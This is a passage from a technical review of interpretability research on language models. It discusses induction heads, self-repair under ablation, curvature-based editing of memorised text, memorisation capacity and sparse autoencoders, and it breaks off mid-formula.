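Induction heads were the first explanation of in-context learning. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) measured in-context learning by how much a model's loss falls between the 50th and the 500th token. In small models with one to three layers and no MLP neurons, this measure improved at about the time induction heads formed, and removing the heads made it worse. But removing most other heads seemed to improve it. For example, if the loss is 4 bits at the 50th token and 3 at the 500th, removing a head that helps with ordinary prediction might raise these to 5 and 3.5, because copying from earlier text makes up for more of the damage later on. The fall in loss would grow from 1 bit to 1.5,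 giving the head a negative share of in-context learning by this measure, even though removing it made the model worse at both points.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. They took the top 2% of heads on each score. In seven models the two groups had no heads in common, and in the others they overlapped by 5% to 15%. The scores were still correlated. In most models, the top heads on either score ranked above about 90% of all heads on the other.

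They then removed heads by replacing their outputs with averages, and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten worked examples in each prompt. Removing induction heads or function-vector heads lowered accuracy more than removing random heads did, and function-vector heads mattered more. But some of the removed heads scored highly as both kinds, so they repeated the test without removing those heads. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads then did about as much damage as removing random ones, while removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy greatly. The two kinds had similar effects in the smallest model, and the gap widened as models grew.

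When Yin and Steinhardt used the older measure, the fall in loss over a long text, the order reversed in models with more than 345 million weights, and induction heads mattered more, although their lead shrank as models grew. Each mechanism's share of "in-context learning" in the same network therefore depends on which of two reasonable definitions a researcher adopts.

The accuracy results are good evidence that larger models can learn from worked examples without most of their pure induction heads, but those heads may still contribute. They could be responsible for any accuracy that remains after the function-vector heads are removed, and one could test this by removing both kinds in the same run. Ablating a finished model also doesn't show how its mechanisms developed. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 in training and function-vector heads at around step 16,000,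 and many function-vector heads started out with high induction scores. Function-vector heads may therefore have needed induction heads in order to form.

### Copying tokens and copying meanings

Even repeating a word can involve two mechanisms. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, distinguish token induction heads, which copy one token at a time, from concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word. To find concept induction heads, they looked for heads that affect the token after next. If a head's output just before the "w" of "waxwing" raises the probability of the later "ax", the head is probably carrying the whole word.

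They gave four models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, a list of ten words and most of a second list, which repeated, translated or otherwise changed the first. The model had to supply the last word. They then replaced the highest-scoring heads of each kind with their average outputs. In Llama-2-7b, the results were as follows:

| Task | Token heads removed | Concept heads removed |
|---|---|---|
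| Copying nonsense tokens | Fails | Little effect |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Little effect | Accuracy falls |
| Copying English words | Little effect | Little effect |

The first two rows are about as clear as ablation results get, because only one of the mechanisms can do each task. It is therefore reasonable to credit the copying step in each task to one kind of head. Either mechanism is enough to copy English words, so removing them one at a time doesn't show how much each contributes.

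The token heads evidently help to preserve exact wording, an effect that shows up in longer outputs but not in a test on single words. With 32 token heads removed, out of 1,024 heads in total, Llama-2-7b began to paraphrase sentences that it had previously copied exactly. "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines" became "I have reread my comments on his lines". Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as a list comprehension, a more compact way to build the same list.

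Concept heads carry information more abstract than spelling. When the researchers copied the outputs of 80 concept heads from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one, the model tended to answer with the Chinese translation of the word in the Spanish prompt. Copying the outputs of function-vector heads instead changed the answer's language but not its meaning.

The separation is less clean in other models. In Pythia-6.9B, removing token heads also hurt performance on translation, synonym and antonym tasks. This model was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the others, and Feucht and colleagues suggest that its two kinds of head may not have fully separated.

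### The weights that predict word pairs

A bigram model predicts the next token from the current one alone, which makes it about as shallow as a predictor can be. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, looked for the part of a language model that behaves like one. They gave every weight outside the embeddings and rescaling steps an on/off switch, then trained the switches to reproduce bigram predictions with as few weights on as possible.

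In Pythia 1B, a subnetwork of about 1.4 million weights, or 0.17% of those outside the embeddings, was enough to approximate a bigram model. Its log-probabilities correlated with the bigram model's at 0.959, compared with 0.632 for the full model. In every model size tested, the correlation stopped improving once the subnetwork had roughly 10 million weights, so the subnetwork is a smaller fraction of a larger model.

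Finding such a subnetwork is weak evidence on its own. When Chang and Bergen put trained embeddings into an otherwise random Pythia 1B and didn't require the subnetwork to be small, they found one whose predictions had a correlation of 0.986 with bigram predictions. A search that can keep or remove hundreds of millions of individual weights can produce bigram predictions from a network whose layers never learned them.

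Removing the bigram subnetwork is a better test. In the trained models, this raised the loss about as much as removing a slightly larger set of weights chosen to preserve the full model's predictions, and sometimes more. Removing the same number of random weights from the same parts of the network had almost no effect. Without the subnetwork, GPT-2 large continued "This is a sentence that" with only line breaks.

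Word pairs account for 0.17% of Pythia 1B if their share is measured by the proportion of weights, and for nearly everything if it is measured by the damage from removal. Neither figure is a sensible estimate of how much of the model's behaviour comes from bigram statistics. The largest part of the subnetwork is in the first MLP layer, which turns a representation of the current token into something closer to a prediction of the next. Later layers build on that result and fail without it, however sophisticated they are, so the network needs both, as in the S and D example.

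### Guesses, heuristics and recalled facts

A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have stored the fact or guessed from a Swedish-sounding name. Studies of factual recall have often counted every correct completion as recall. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) checked 1,209 correct GPT-2 XL completions from an influential earlier study. They judged that 510 probably relied on heuristics, and that 365 concerned subjects too obscure for the model to have memorised.

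They then built four cleaner sets of prompts. A prediction counted as confident if it stayed among the model's top three answers in at least five rewordings of the question, and as guesswork otherwise. The heuristics set contained confident answers about invented people, whom the model cannot have read about. The exact recall set contained correct, confident answers about well-known subjects, with no detectable cue in the name or wording. The fourth set contained ordinary sentences that don't ask for a fact.

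The researchers applied causal tracing, a form of activation patching. The experimenter corrupts the model's representation of the subject, restores the original activations in one place at a time, and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. In a separate test, they prevented the last token from attending to the subject. The results for GPT-2 XL differed by class:

| Class | Where restoring activations helps most | Fall in probability without attention to the subject |
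|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Middle MLP layers, at the end of the subject's name | About 80% |
| Heuristics | No clear location | Little or none |
| Guesswork | Late layers, at the last token | About 40% |
| Ordinary text | Late layers, at the last token | About 7% |

The heuristics include answers that the wording alone suggests, such as "London" after "was born in", whoever the subject is. The result for heuristics would be odd if they all depended on names.

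Saynova and colleagues also traced a mixture of exact recall, heuristics and guesswork in nearly equal parts. The average looked like exact recall, so a researcher who saw only the average would conclude that the model retrieves facts from its middle layers, even though two thirds of the examples were heuristics or guesswork.

There is some encouraging evidence that researchers could sort and count all of a model's answers this way. A small classifier that used only the tracing results picked the right one of the four classes 72% to 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But the classes also differ in their prompts, and an invented name may produce different activations from a famous one whatever method the model uses. The sorting also leaves out the hardest cases, in which the model could use both routes at once. Astrid Lindgren, for example, is famous and has a Swedish-sounding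 name, so the criteria for clean examples exclude prompts about her from both sets. Because the researchers chose unambiguous prompts, the sizes of the sets don't show what share of the model's answers comes from each route.

### When the prompt contradicts a stored fact

Researchers can also compare two mechanisms by using prompts for which they produce different answers. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". Copying from the prompt gives "Google", while recalling the fact gives "Apple". GPT-2 small, with 117 million weights, favoured the copied answer in 96% of 10,000 prompts.

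Two attention heads supplied about 70% of all the attention heads' contributions in favour of the true answer, "Apple". This percentage is meaningful because direct contributions to logits add up. However, the two heads mostly lower the score of the copied answer, "Google", and do little to raise the score of "Apple". The 70% therefore measures how much they suppress copying, and provides little information about how strongly the model recalls the fact.

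Removing both heads cut the proportion of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. Multiplying their attention to the false answer by five raised the proportion of true answers to 50%. Doing the same to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised it from 30% to 50%. These experiments show that a few heads can control the outcome, but the 50% results from an artificial setting and doesn't measure the balance in the normal model.

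That balance is also fragile. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main findings after removing many prompts about facts the model didn't know. When they then changed the second sentence into a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?", the unmodified GPT-2 small gave the true answer 49.8% of the time instead of 5%. Rewording the prompt had about the same effect as amplifying the two heads.

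The results also depended on subject matter. More than half of the original prompts were about vehicles or computers, and many of those product names contain the answer, as in "Honda Aviator". Amplifying the heads made true answers the majority in only three subject categories. In Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues found no small group of heads with comparable control, and their interventions raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. They can't tell whether control is spread over more heads in Llama or their method failed to find the right ones.

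### How networks compensate for missing parts

Ablating one part of a network often changes how the rest behaves, contrary to what all these ablations assume. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compared two measures of a layer's importance in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family as it completed factual statements. A layer's direct effect is what its output adds to the answer's logit, and its total effect is how far that logit falls when the researchers replace the output with one from another prompt.

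For most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than its direct effect, even though removing a layer should also harm later layers that depend on it. In one example, the researchers disabled the attention heads in layer 18, and the attention heads in layer 20 then contributed more to the answer than before. Late MLP layers, which normally push the answer's score down, also pushed it down less. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads, and researchers now usually call it self-repair.

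Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for individual attention heads on ordinary training text, using several families of models. They define it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit, and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is -0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3, so other parts of the network have replaced 60% of the loss.

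Self-repair occurred for many heads in later layers, but not at a constant rate. For a single head, the amount of self-repair varied widely from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

Possibly 30% of self-repair comes from the rescaling step before the logits. This step divides the residual stream by a factor $S$, which is proportional to the stream's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the step divides by a smaller factor, $S'$, and everything that remains counts for more:

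$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

If the original logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.20 - 0.51 = -0.31. The 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the head's contribution, even though no other component has compensated for the head.

Because of self-repair, the shares measured by ablation don't add up to the total. If 20 heads each add 0.5 to a logit of 10, and removing any one of them lowers it by 0.2, the 20 ablations together account for only 4 of the 10 points. Self-repair also distorts the proportions, because it affects some mechanisms more than others. If a shallow mechanism with 60% self-repair and an internal model with none contributed equally to the logit, ablation would make the internal model look two and a half times as important.

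Self-repair also differs from ordinary redundancy, in which two mechanisms are both active and either is enough, so both are part of how the intact network gets its answer. In self-repair, a backup mechanism becomes active only after an ablation and contributed nothing before it. The accuracy that remains after the ablation may therefore come from a mechanism the intact network wasn't using.

A recent account disputes that anything new happens after the ablation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair comes from counterweights, components that always push against a certain signal. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to a logit and a counterweight responds by subtracting 0.3, for a net gain of 0.2. Removing the head also removes the reason for the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.2. The numbers are the same as in the previous example of self-repair,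 but no backup has switched on. In their model, the response of a component $r$ is a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is the size of the intervention, and the fixed slope $\gamma_r$ determines whether the component opposes or reinforces the lost signal. Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 downstream directions in four models, and 68 of them fitted this rule.

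This would explain why the late MLP layers in the Chinchilla model pushed down less after an ablation. It is harder to reconcile with the varied behaviour that Rushing and Nanda found on ordinary text. Ahmad and colleagues also tested only one task, judging factual statements. If they are right, though, self-repair is predictable enough to correct for. Researchers could gradually vary the strength of a signal, measure the slopes, and separate a component's own contribution from the response of the components that counteract it.

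### Designs that reduce the problem

The simplest precaution is to hold the later parts of the network fixed. Olsson and colleagues froze attention patterns in some of their ablations, and Rushing and Nanda froze the outputs of all later components to isolate the effect of rescaling. Freezing all later components prevents them from compensating for an ablation and leaves only the direct effect. But it also hides what the ablated component contributes through later ones, which is likely to be most of what an internal model contributes. A board representation in Othello-GPT, for example, matters only because later neurons use it. Reporting both direct and total effects is therefore safer than relying on either alone.

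The measured effect of removing a head also depends on what replaces its output. In Rushing and Nanda's tests on one head of Pythia-160M, setting the output to zero triggered compensation through rescaling on every token examined, compared with 91% of tokens when they used an output from unrelated text. Zeroing another head could raise the correct token's logit even when that head was helping to predict it. Outputs from other text give noisier results, which have to be averaged over many replacements.

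Removing suspected backups together is more informative than removing them separately. For example, removing both kinds of induction head from Llama-2-7b at once would show whether English copying then fails. But it is hard to know which components to include, because self-repair can come from different neurons on different prompts.

Chang and Bergen suggest adding circuits instead of removing them. One would start with only the bigram subnetwork, add one circuit at a time, and measure how much closer each one brings the predictions to the full model's. Each addition would build on something simple and well understood, with fewer unknown components available to compensate. The order would still matter wherever one circuit depends on another.

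## Separating memorisation from reasoning in the weights

Ablation studies start with known components, such as a particular set of attention heads. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) instead used loss curvature to sort the weights of whole layers by how widely a model uses them. They reasoned that weights storing one memorised passage matter only for that passage, while those behind a general skill matter for many inputs.

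### Curvature for one example and on average

Once a model has finished training, small changes to its weights mostly make the loss worse. Curvature measures how quickly. If the weights move a small distance $d$ in some direction, the loss rises by about

$$\Delta L \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,h\,d^2$$

where $h$ is the curvature in that direction. Directions with high curvature are sharp, and those with low curvature are flat.

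Earlier research had found that the loss on a memorised example is unusually sharp, because a small change to the weights is enough to spoil an exact string. But averaging over many examples makes the directions used for memorisation look flat. Suppose 10,000 training passages all use one direction in the weights, each with a curvature of 2, so the average is 2. Only one memorised passage uses a second direction, with a curvature of 100, so the average is 0.01. The second direction is 50 times as sharp as the first for the memorised passage, but its average curvature is 200 times smaller.

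The full table of curvatures is the Hessian, which influence functions also need and which is too large to compute. Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC, which handles one weight matrix at a time and builds its table from two much smaller ones:

$$F \approx G \otimes A, \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[g g^{\top}], \qquad A = \mathbb{E}[a a^{\top}]$$

Here $a$ is the list of activations that enter the matrix, and $g$ is the gradient at its output, which measures how much a small change in each output would change the loss. $A$ records which activations tend to be large together, and $G$ does the same for gradients. The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every entry of one table by every entry of the other. For a matrix with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full table has a trillion entries, while $A$ and $G$ have a million each. However, K-FAC leaves out any link between the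 incoming activations and the output gradients.

The edit then works as follows:

1. Run about 20 million tokens of training text through the model, record $a$ and $g$ at the MLP matrices, and average them into $A$ and $G$.
2. Break each table down into its eigenvectors, which are independent patterns of activations or gradients. Each has an eigenvalue that measures its strength.
3. Pair every gradient pattern $u_i$ with every activation pattern $v_j$. Each pair is a direction in which the weight matrix can change, and its curvature is the product of the two eigenvalues.
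4. Rewrite the weight matrix as a weighted sum of these pairs, $W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^{\top}$.
5. Keep the pairs with the highest curvature until they account for 60% of the total, and set the other coefficients $C_{ij}$ to zero.

Suppose the eigenvalues are 10 and 1 for $G$ and 5 and 1 for $A$. The four pairs have curvatures of 50, 10, 5 and 1, which add up to 66. The first pair alone accounts for 76% of the total, which is more than the 60% the edit has to keep, so the edit discards the other three. The edit can therefore remove most of the directions while keeping most of the curvature.

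The calculation can be done without knowing which passages the model has memorised, but the researchers used known memorised passages to decide where to apply it. They tried many combinations of layers and thresholds, and settled on two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25.

### What the edit damaged

The main tests used OLMo-2 7B, whose training text is public. The researchers collected passages that the model could recite, meaning that it reproduced the next 48 tokens exactly when given the first 64. After the edit, it recited only 3.4% of the passages they had held back for testing and 16.1% of a separate set of historical quotations. Perplexity on other text rose from 19.0 to 22.8, an increase in loss of about a quarter of a bit per token.

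Other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

| Kind of task | Accuracy after the edit (% of original) |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106 |
| Questions with the source text supplied (open-book) | 93–99 |
| Factual questions from memory (closed-book) | 74–86 |
| Mathematics | 66–74 |
| Verbatim recitation | 3–16 |

The edit could damage one step of a solution and leave the rest intact. In one school maths problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The original and edited models wrote the same explanation, including the correct results 4 × 20 = 80 and 2 × 80 = 160. Both then wrote the sum 20 + 80 + 160, but the original model got 260 and the edited model got 220.

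Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It barely changed for common relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% for the chief executives of companies. This would be expected if widely repeated facts rely on directions that many inputs share.

The ranges in the table cover a selection of benchmarks, and results outside the selection vary more. On a test of multistep arithmetic, accuracy fell from 29.2% to 11.6%, which is 40% of the original. The percentages also aren't comparable between tasks, because guessing helps more on some than on others. The original model got 76.4% of true-or-false questions about Boolean expressions right. A model that could only guess would get about 50% right, which is 65% of the original score. The edited model kept about the same share of its score on GSM8K, where guessing hardly helps.

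The edited model improved on the Boolean questions, to 81.2%. But in the example of an improved answer that Merullo and colleagues give, it still wrongly evaluates "False or not True" as true. It reaches the correct final answer only because the expression ends in "and False".

### How well curvature isolates memorised text

Recitation is easy to disrupt. The researchers also tried an edit that does not use curvature and instead removes the directions in which a weight matrix stretches its input least. This edit reduced recitation to 3.0% for the training passages and 17.5% for the quotations, with a perplexity of 22.5. The fall in recitation after the curvature-based edit is therefore weak evidence that curvature in particular identifies memorised text.

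Direct measurements of the activations are better evidence, though the separation is modest. At the input to one late MLP layer, memorised passages activated the flattest half of the directions 23% more strongly than ordinary text did, while ordinary text activated the sharpest tenth 26% more strongly. The two kinds of text evidently activate many of the same directions.

The clearest result comes from an image classifier, because the researchers knew exactly what it had to memorise. They trained it with random labels on 10% of its images. Before the edit, it gave the memorised wrong label for 81.6% of these images. Afterwards, it gave that label for 3.5% and the true label for 66.5%, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The network had already learned a general way to recognise the images, but memorisation had been overriding it.

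The edit doesn't necessarily erase memorised text from a language model. In a stress test, the edited model reproduced an average of 13.3 tokens exactly when the position of the prompts was perturbed, compared with 6.6 when it was given the original prompts. Merullo and colleagues also expect that memorised text may resurface after further training. Most of it may be stored outside the layers they edited. Eichin and colleagues found memorisation spread across the whole network in the Pythia models, with peaks in the lowest layers and in the MLPs.

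### Why the percentages are not shares of behaviour

A maths problem takes several steps, and one mistake makes the answer wrong. Suppose the edit lowers the accuracy of each calculation from 99% to 90%. On problems with five calculations, the score falls from 95% to 59%, so the model keeps 62% of its score although it still gets nine calculations in ten right. The 66% for GSM8K therefore doesn't show that a third of the model's mathematics comes from memorisation.

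The percentages also depend on the threshold. Keeping 80% of the curvature instead of 60% would remove fewer directions, and there is no reason to regard either result as the true contribution of memorisation. A task whose score survives the edit may still use flat directions, because those left in the unedited layers may have made up for the loss.

A more basic problem is that curvature measures how widely a model uses a direction, and a direction can be narrowly used without being shallow. Few passages of web text contain sums, so a general procedure for addition would matter for few inputs and look flat on average, just as a table of stored sums would. The small group of neurons that adds both numbers and months in Llama could easily fall on the flat side, and so could an internal model of a chessboard. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that the flat directions may contain "precise and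 sophisticated structure" as well as memorised items or narrow heuristics.

Conversely, an edit that removes flat directions should leave the shallowest statistics in place. Word frequencies and common word pairs help to predict nearly every sentence, so the weights behind them should be among the most sharply curved.

Changing the text used for the measurement might distinguish a rarely used procedure from a table of stored answers. If the text contained only sums, every input would use a general procedure for addition, so the procedure's directions should look sharp. Stored answers should still look flat, because each sum would use a different one.

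Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, show how much the choice of data can matter. They studied networks small enough to compute each layer's curvature exactly, including an image classifier that had memorised 500 images of random noise. In the classifier's first layer, about 45 of the sharpest directions gave nearly full accuracy on real images but less than 30% on the noise. In its last layer, accuracy on both rose together.

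When the classifier had memorised wrong labels for 10% of its real images, the separation was clearest if the researchers computed the curvature from correctly labelled images only. When they included all the images, the separation weakened in some layers and disappeared when they edited the whole network at once. This limits the use of curvature for discovering what a model has memorised, because the clearest results require knowing that beforehand. Bernstein and colleagues also show that useful features can be too weak to distinguish from noise, so the edit removes them too. They warn that the pattern may change in larger models.

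Their most encouraging result came from a small transformer that first learned a general way to solve regression problems from examples in the prompt, then memorised its training problems and got worse at new ones. Removing the flat directions from one MLP layer recovered about half the performance it had lost on new problems.

### How many bits a model can memorise

Curvature locates memorisation but doesn't measure how much there is. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures the amount in bits. Its method is based on the fact that a good predictor can compress text. If a model gives a passage probability $p$, the passage can be encoded with the model's help in about $-\log_2 p$ bits.

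A trained model may compress a passage well because it memorised the passage or because it learned English. To separate these, Morris and colleagues compare the model with a reference model that stands for general knowledge of the language, usually a larger one trained on much more text. What they call unintended memorisation is the extra compression that only the trained model provides:

$$\mathrm{mem}_U(x) = \log_2 \frac{\max\{p_{\text{model}}(x),\; p_{\text{ref}}(x)\}}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

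Suppose a passage takes 200 bits to write down without any model, 60 with the reference model and 40 with the trained model. The trained model saves 160 bits. Of these, 20 are unintended memorisation and 140 are generalisation, so memorisation accounts for 12.5% of the saving.

Unlike the retention figures, this measure gives a real share, because its two parts add up to the whole. But it separates what is specific to one passage from what holds for text in general, and shallow statistics belong to the second part. A model that used only word frequencies and n-gram counts could therefore score highly on generalisation. A famous quotation that both models have memorised would also count as generalisation, because the trained model compresses it no better than the reference model does.

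To measure the most a model can memorise, the researchers trained small GPT-style transformers on random tokens, which contain no patterns to generalise from. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence of 64 tokens carries 704. As they added sequences, the amount each model memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (weight). One model with 6.86 million parameters stored 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 sequences. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

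The figure varies between studies. Morris and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about 2 bits, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated their measurement with random labels and got about 0.8 bits. Training doesn't always find the most efficient way to store data, so these are all amounts that models stored, not upper limits on what they could store.

Even so, 3.6 bits per parameter is useful for a rough calculation. Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could memorise about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per training token, so it can't have memorised most of its training text. It could still have memorised a small part very well, and if people often ask about that part, memorisation could have a large role in its answers.

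With real text, the models memorised individual passages until they ran out of capacity. As the training set grew past that point, unintended memorisation fell and the models did better on new text. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that can no longer store each passage separately has to share information between them. Capacity can't be the only factor, though. In *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, Ali (2026) trained tiny transformers to combine rules in new ways and varied only when weight decay, a pressure towards smaller weights, was active. Starting it 100 steps later raised average accuracy on new combinations from 15% to 61%.

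Morris and colleagues also found that, when the training set was large and free of duplicates, models were about as likely to give exact completions of training passages as of passages they had never seen. Exact reproduction therefore does not prove memorisation, and the same caveat applies to the recitation scores for OLMo-2. One of the "memorised" passages that Merullo and colleagues print is a list of numbers that mostly rise by ten. The edited model continued it correctly for several numbers before making a mistake, and a model could get those numbers right without having stored the list.

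### One direction for reasoning and recall

A different line of work looks for the balance between reasoning and recall in the activations. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied four families of models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They averaged a model's activations at the last token of many questions that require reasoning, such as "What is the answer of (5+2)*3?", and did the same for questions that require recall, such as the capital of the USA. The difference between the two averages is a direction in the residual stream:

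$$r = \bar h_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar h_{\text{recall}}$$

GPT-4o had scored many of the questions from 0 to 1 for how much reasoning they need. A question's position along $r$ correlated with this score at 0.84 in Llama 3 8B and 0.75 in Mistral 7B. Programming problems, which seem to need both memorisation and reasoning, fell near the middle.

A position along this line doesn't measure how much of an answer comes from reasoning and how much from memory. GPT-4o rated the questions, not how the model answered them. The position also comes from the moment before the model writes the first token of its answer, so it may reflect only the kind of question the model has received. A model could recognise a maths problem and then recall the answer rather than work it out.

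Hong and colleagues therefore also intervened, adding a multiple of $r$ to the activations for reasoning questions and subtracting one for recall questions. Accuracy usually rose, but by very different amounts. On reasoning questions from the MMLU-Pro exam, the gain was 15.5 points in Gemma 2 9B and 0.9 in Mistral 7B. The direction evidently affects performance, but they tuned the strength of the intervention on each kind of task, so some gain was likely.

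Another of their tests is less convincing because it used only questions the model had got wrong, so changing the answers could not lower accuracy. They collected 184 such questions whose position along $r$ disagreed with GPT-4o's score. Pushing the activations to the other side raised accuracy from zero to 21%.

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) tested whether such a direction survives further training in Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model, using 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions of similar length. A single direction separated the two groups with 99.75% accuracy. But a classifier based only on which words each question contained reached 96%, so vocabulary differences could explain most of the separation.

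Nabi then compared this model with a version that other developers had trained further by reinforcement learning. A direction computed from the new model's activations again separated the questions almost perfectly, but its average cosine similarity with the old direction was only 0.45, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles. Two random directions in 1,024 dimensions would usually have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero, so the new direction retained part of the old one.

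To compare a model before and after training, researchers would therefore have to find the direction again each time, and the two scales might not match. Nabi's study covers one small model and one version of it. It doesn't report how well the old direction works in the new model or test whether the direction affects the model's answers.

### Splitting the weights into parts

Curvature sorts directions by how widely a model uses them on average. Parameter decomposition tries to find out which parts of the weights a model needs for each token. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a later project at Goodfire, split every weight matrix of a small language model, apart from those that convert tokens to and from activations, into a sum of simple parts. Each part looks for one pattern $v_c$ in the activations and writes one pattern $u_c$ in response.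 A second network estimates how necessary each part is at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. If this estimate is $g_c$, the model should give nearly the same output with the weights

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^{\top}, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

for any choice of $m_c$ within the limits. A part with an estimate of 1 has to stay at full strength, while one with an estimate of 0 can be at full strength, half strength or absent. Training rewards decompositions in which few parts are necessary at any one token.

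This test is stricter than an ordinary ablation because it allows any combination of the unneeded parts to be removed. Suppose one part adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that only removed all the unneeded parts together would count both as unnecessary. Removing either one alone changes the output, so the stricter test counts both as necessary. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the researchers sample some at random and search for others that do as much damage as possible.

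In an OR gate, where either of two mechanisms is enough, the rule doesn't determine which one to keep. As with faithful circuits, the decomposition can keep either one and mark the other as removable.

The model has four layers and 67 million weights, about 28 million of them outside the embeddings. According to the online version of the paper, the researchers allowed for 38,912 parts, but only about 10,000 were in use, and the model needs an average of 205 at each token. Many of the parts respond to something recognisable, such as punctuation, the word "it" or forms of the verb "to be". When the researchers edited parts by hand, they changed how the model predicts emoticons, which is good evidence that some parts do what their descriptions suggest.

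How much performance the parts recover depends on which ones stay switched on:

| Parts in use | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded parts weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Roughly, only the parts marked as needed | 2.94–3.02 | 8–12% |

The last column compares each version with earlier stages of the original model. A figure of 8% means that the version predicts text no better than the original did after 8% of its training. The same result looks better when measured by loss, since 3.02 is only 11% higher than the original model's loss. The comparison with training stages may be more relevant here, because language models mostly learn word frequencies and short runs of words early in training. A decomposition that matches only an early stage could therefore be missing much of what the model learned later.

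The decomposition also fails when the researchers search harder for damaging combinations. The output had changed moderately after 20 search steps, and after 160 it had little in common with the original.

The method does not label parts as shallow or deep. A researcher could sort by hand the 205 parts needed at a typical token, but the proportion that respond to surface features would not measure how much those parts contribute to the prediction.

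The method also has difficulty with larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied it to one weight matrix in Gemma-2-2B. They gave a language model four examples of text that activate a part and one that doesn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. It succeeded 20% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. It succeeded 62% of the time on parts found by their own method, which ties each part to a readable feature of the activations. They also applied their method to a matrix in Qwen-3-8B, but splitting one matrix at a time doesn't show how well the parts would reproduce the whole model's behaviour.

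## Attempts to account for a whole frontier model

To say what share of a whole model's behaviour comes from shallow statistics, researchers would have to describe most of its computation and then sort the parts by kind. Researchers have tried to describe a model with 67 million weights using parameter decomposition, but the description recovered only part of the model's performance. Several teams have worked on describing frontier models, the most capable of their time, which are far larger. There has been much less work on sorting the parts.

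### Sixteen million features in GPT-4

Individual neurons can be poor units for describing a model, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite the model's activations as a combination of a few features, chosen from a very large set. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to one recognisable concept.

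Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million features on OpenAI's GPT-4. It works in two steps:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations and $b$ is a fixed offset. The table $W_{\text{enc}}$ gives every feature a score, and TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero. $W_{\text{dec}}$ then turns these scores back into a list of activations, $\hat{x}$. Training makes $\hat{x}$ as close as possible to $x$.

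The researchers ran GPT-4 with $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$ at one layer, five sixths of the way through the network. It then predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. By another common measure, the same autoencoder scored 98.2%. That measure compares the loss with the autoencoder, $L_{\text{SAE}}$, to the loss when the experimenter sets the activations to zero, $L_0$:

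$$\frac{L_0 - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_0 - L}$$

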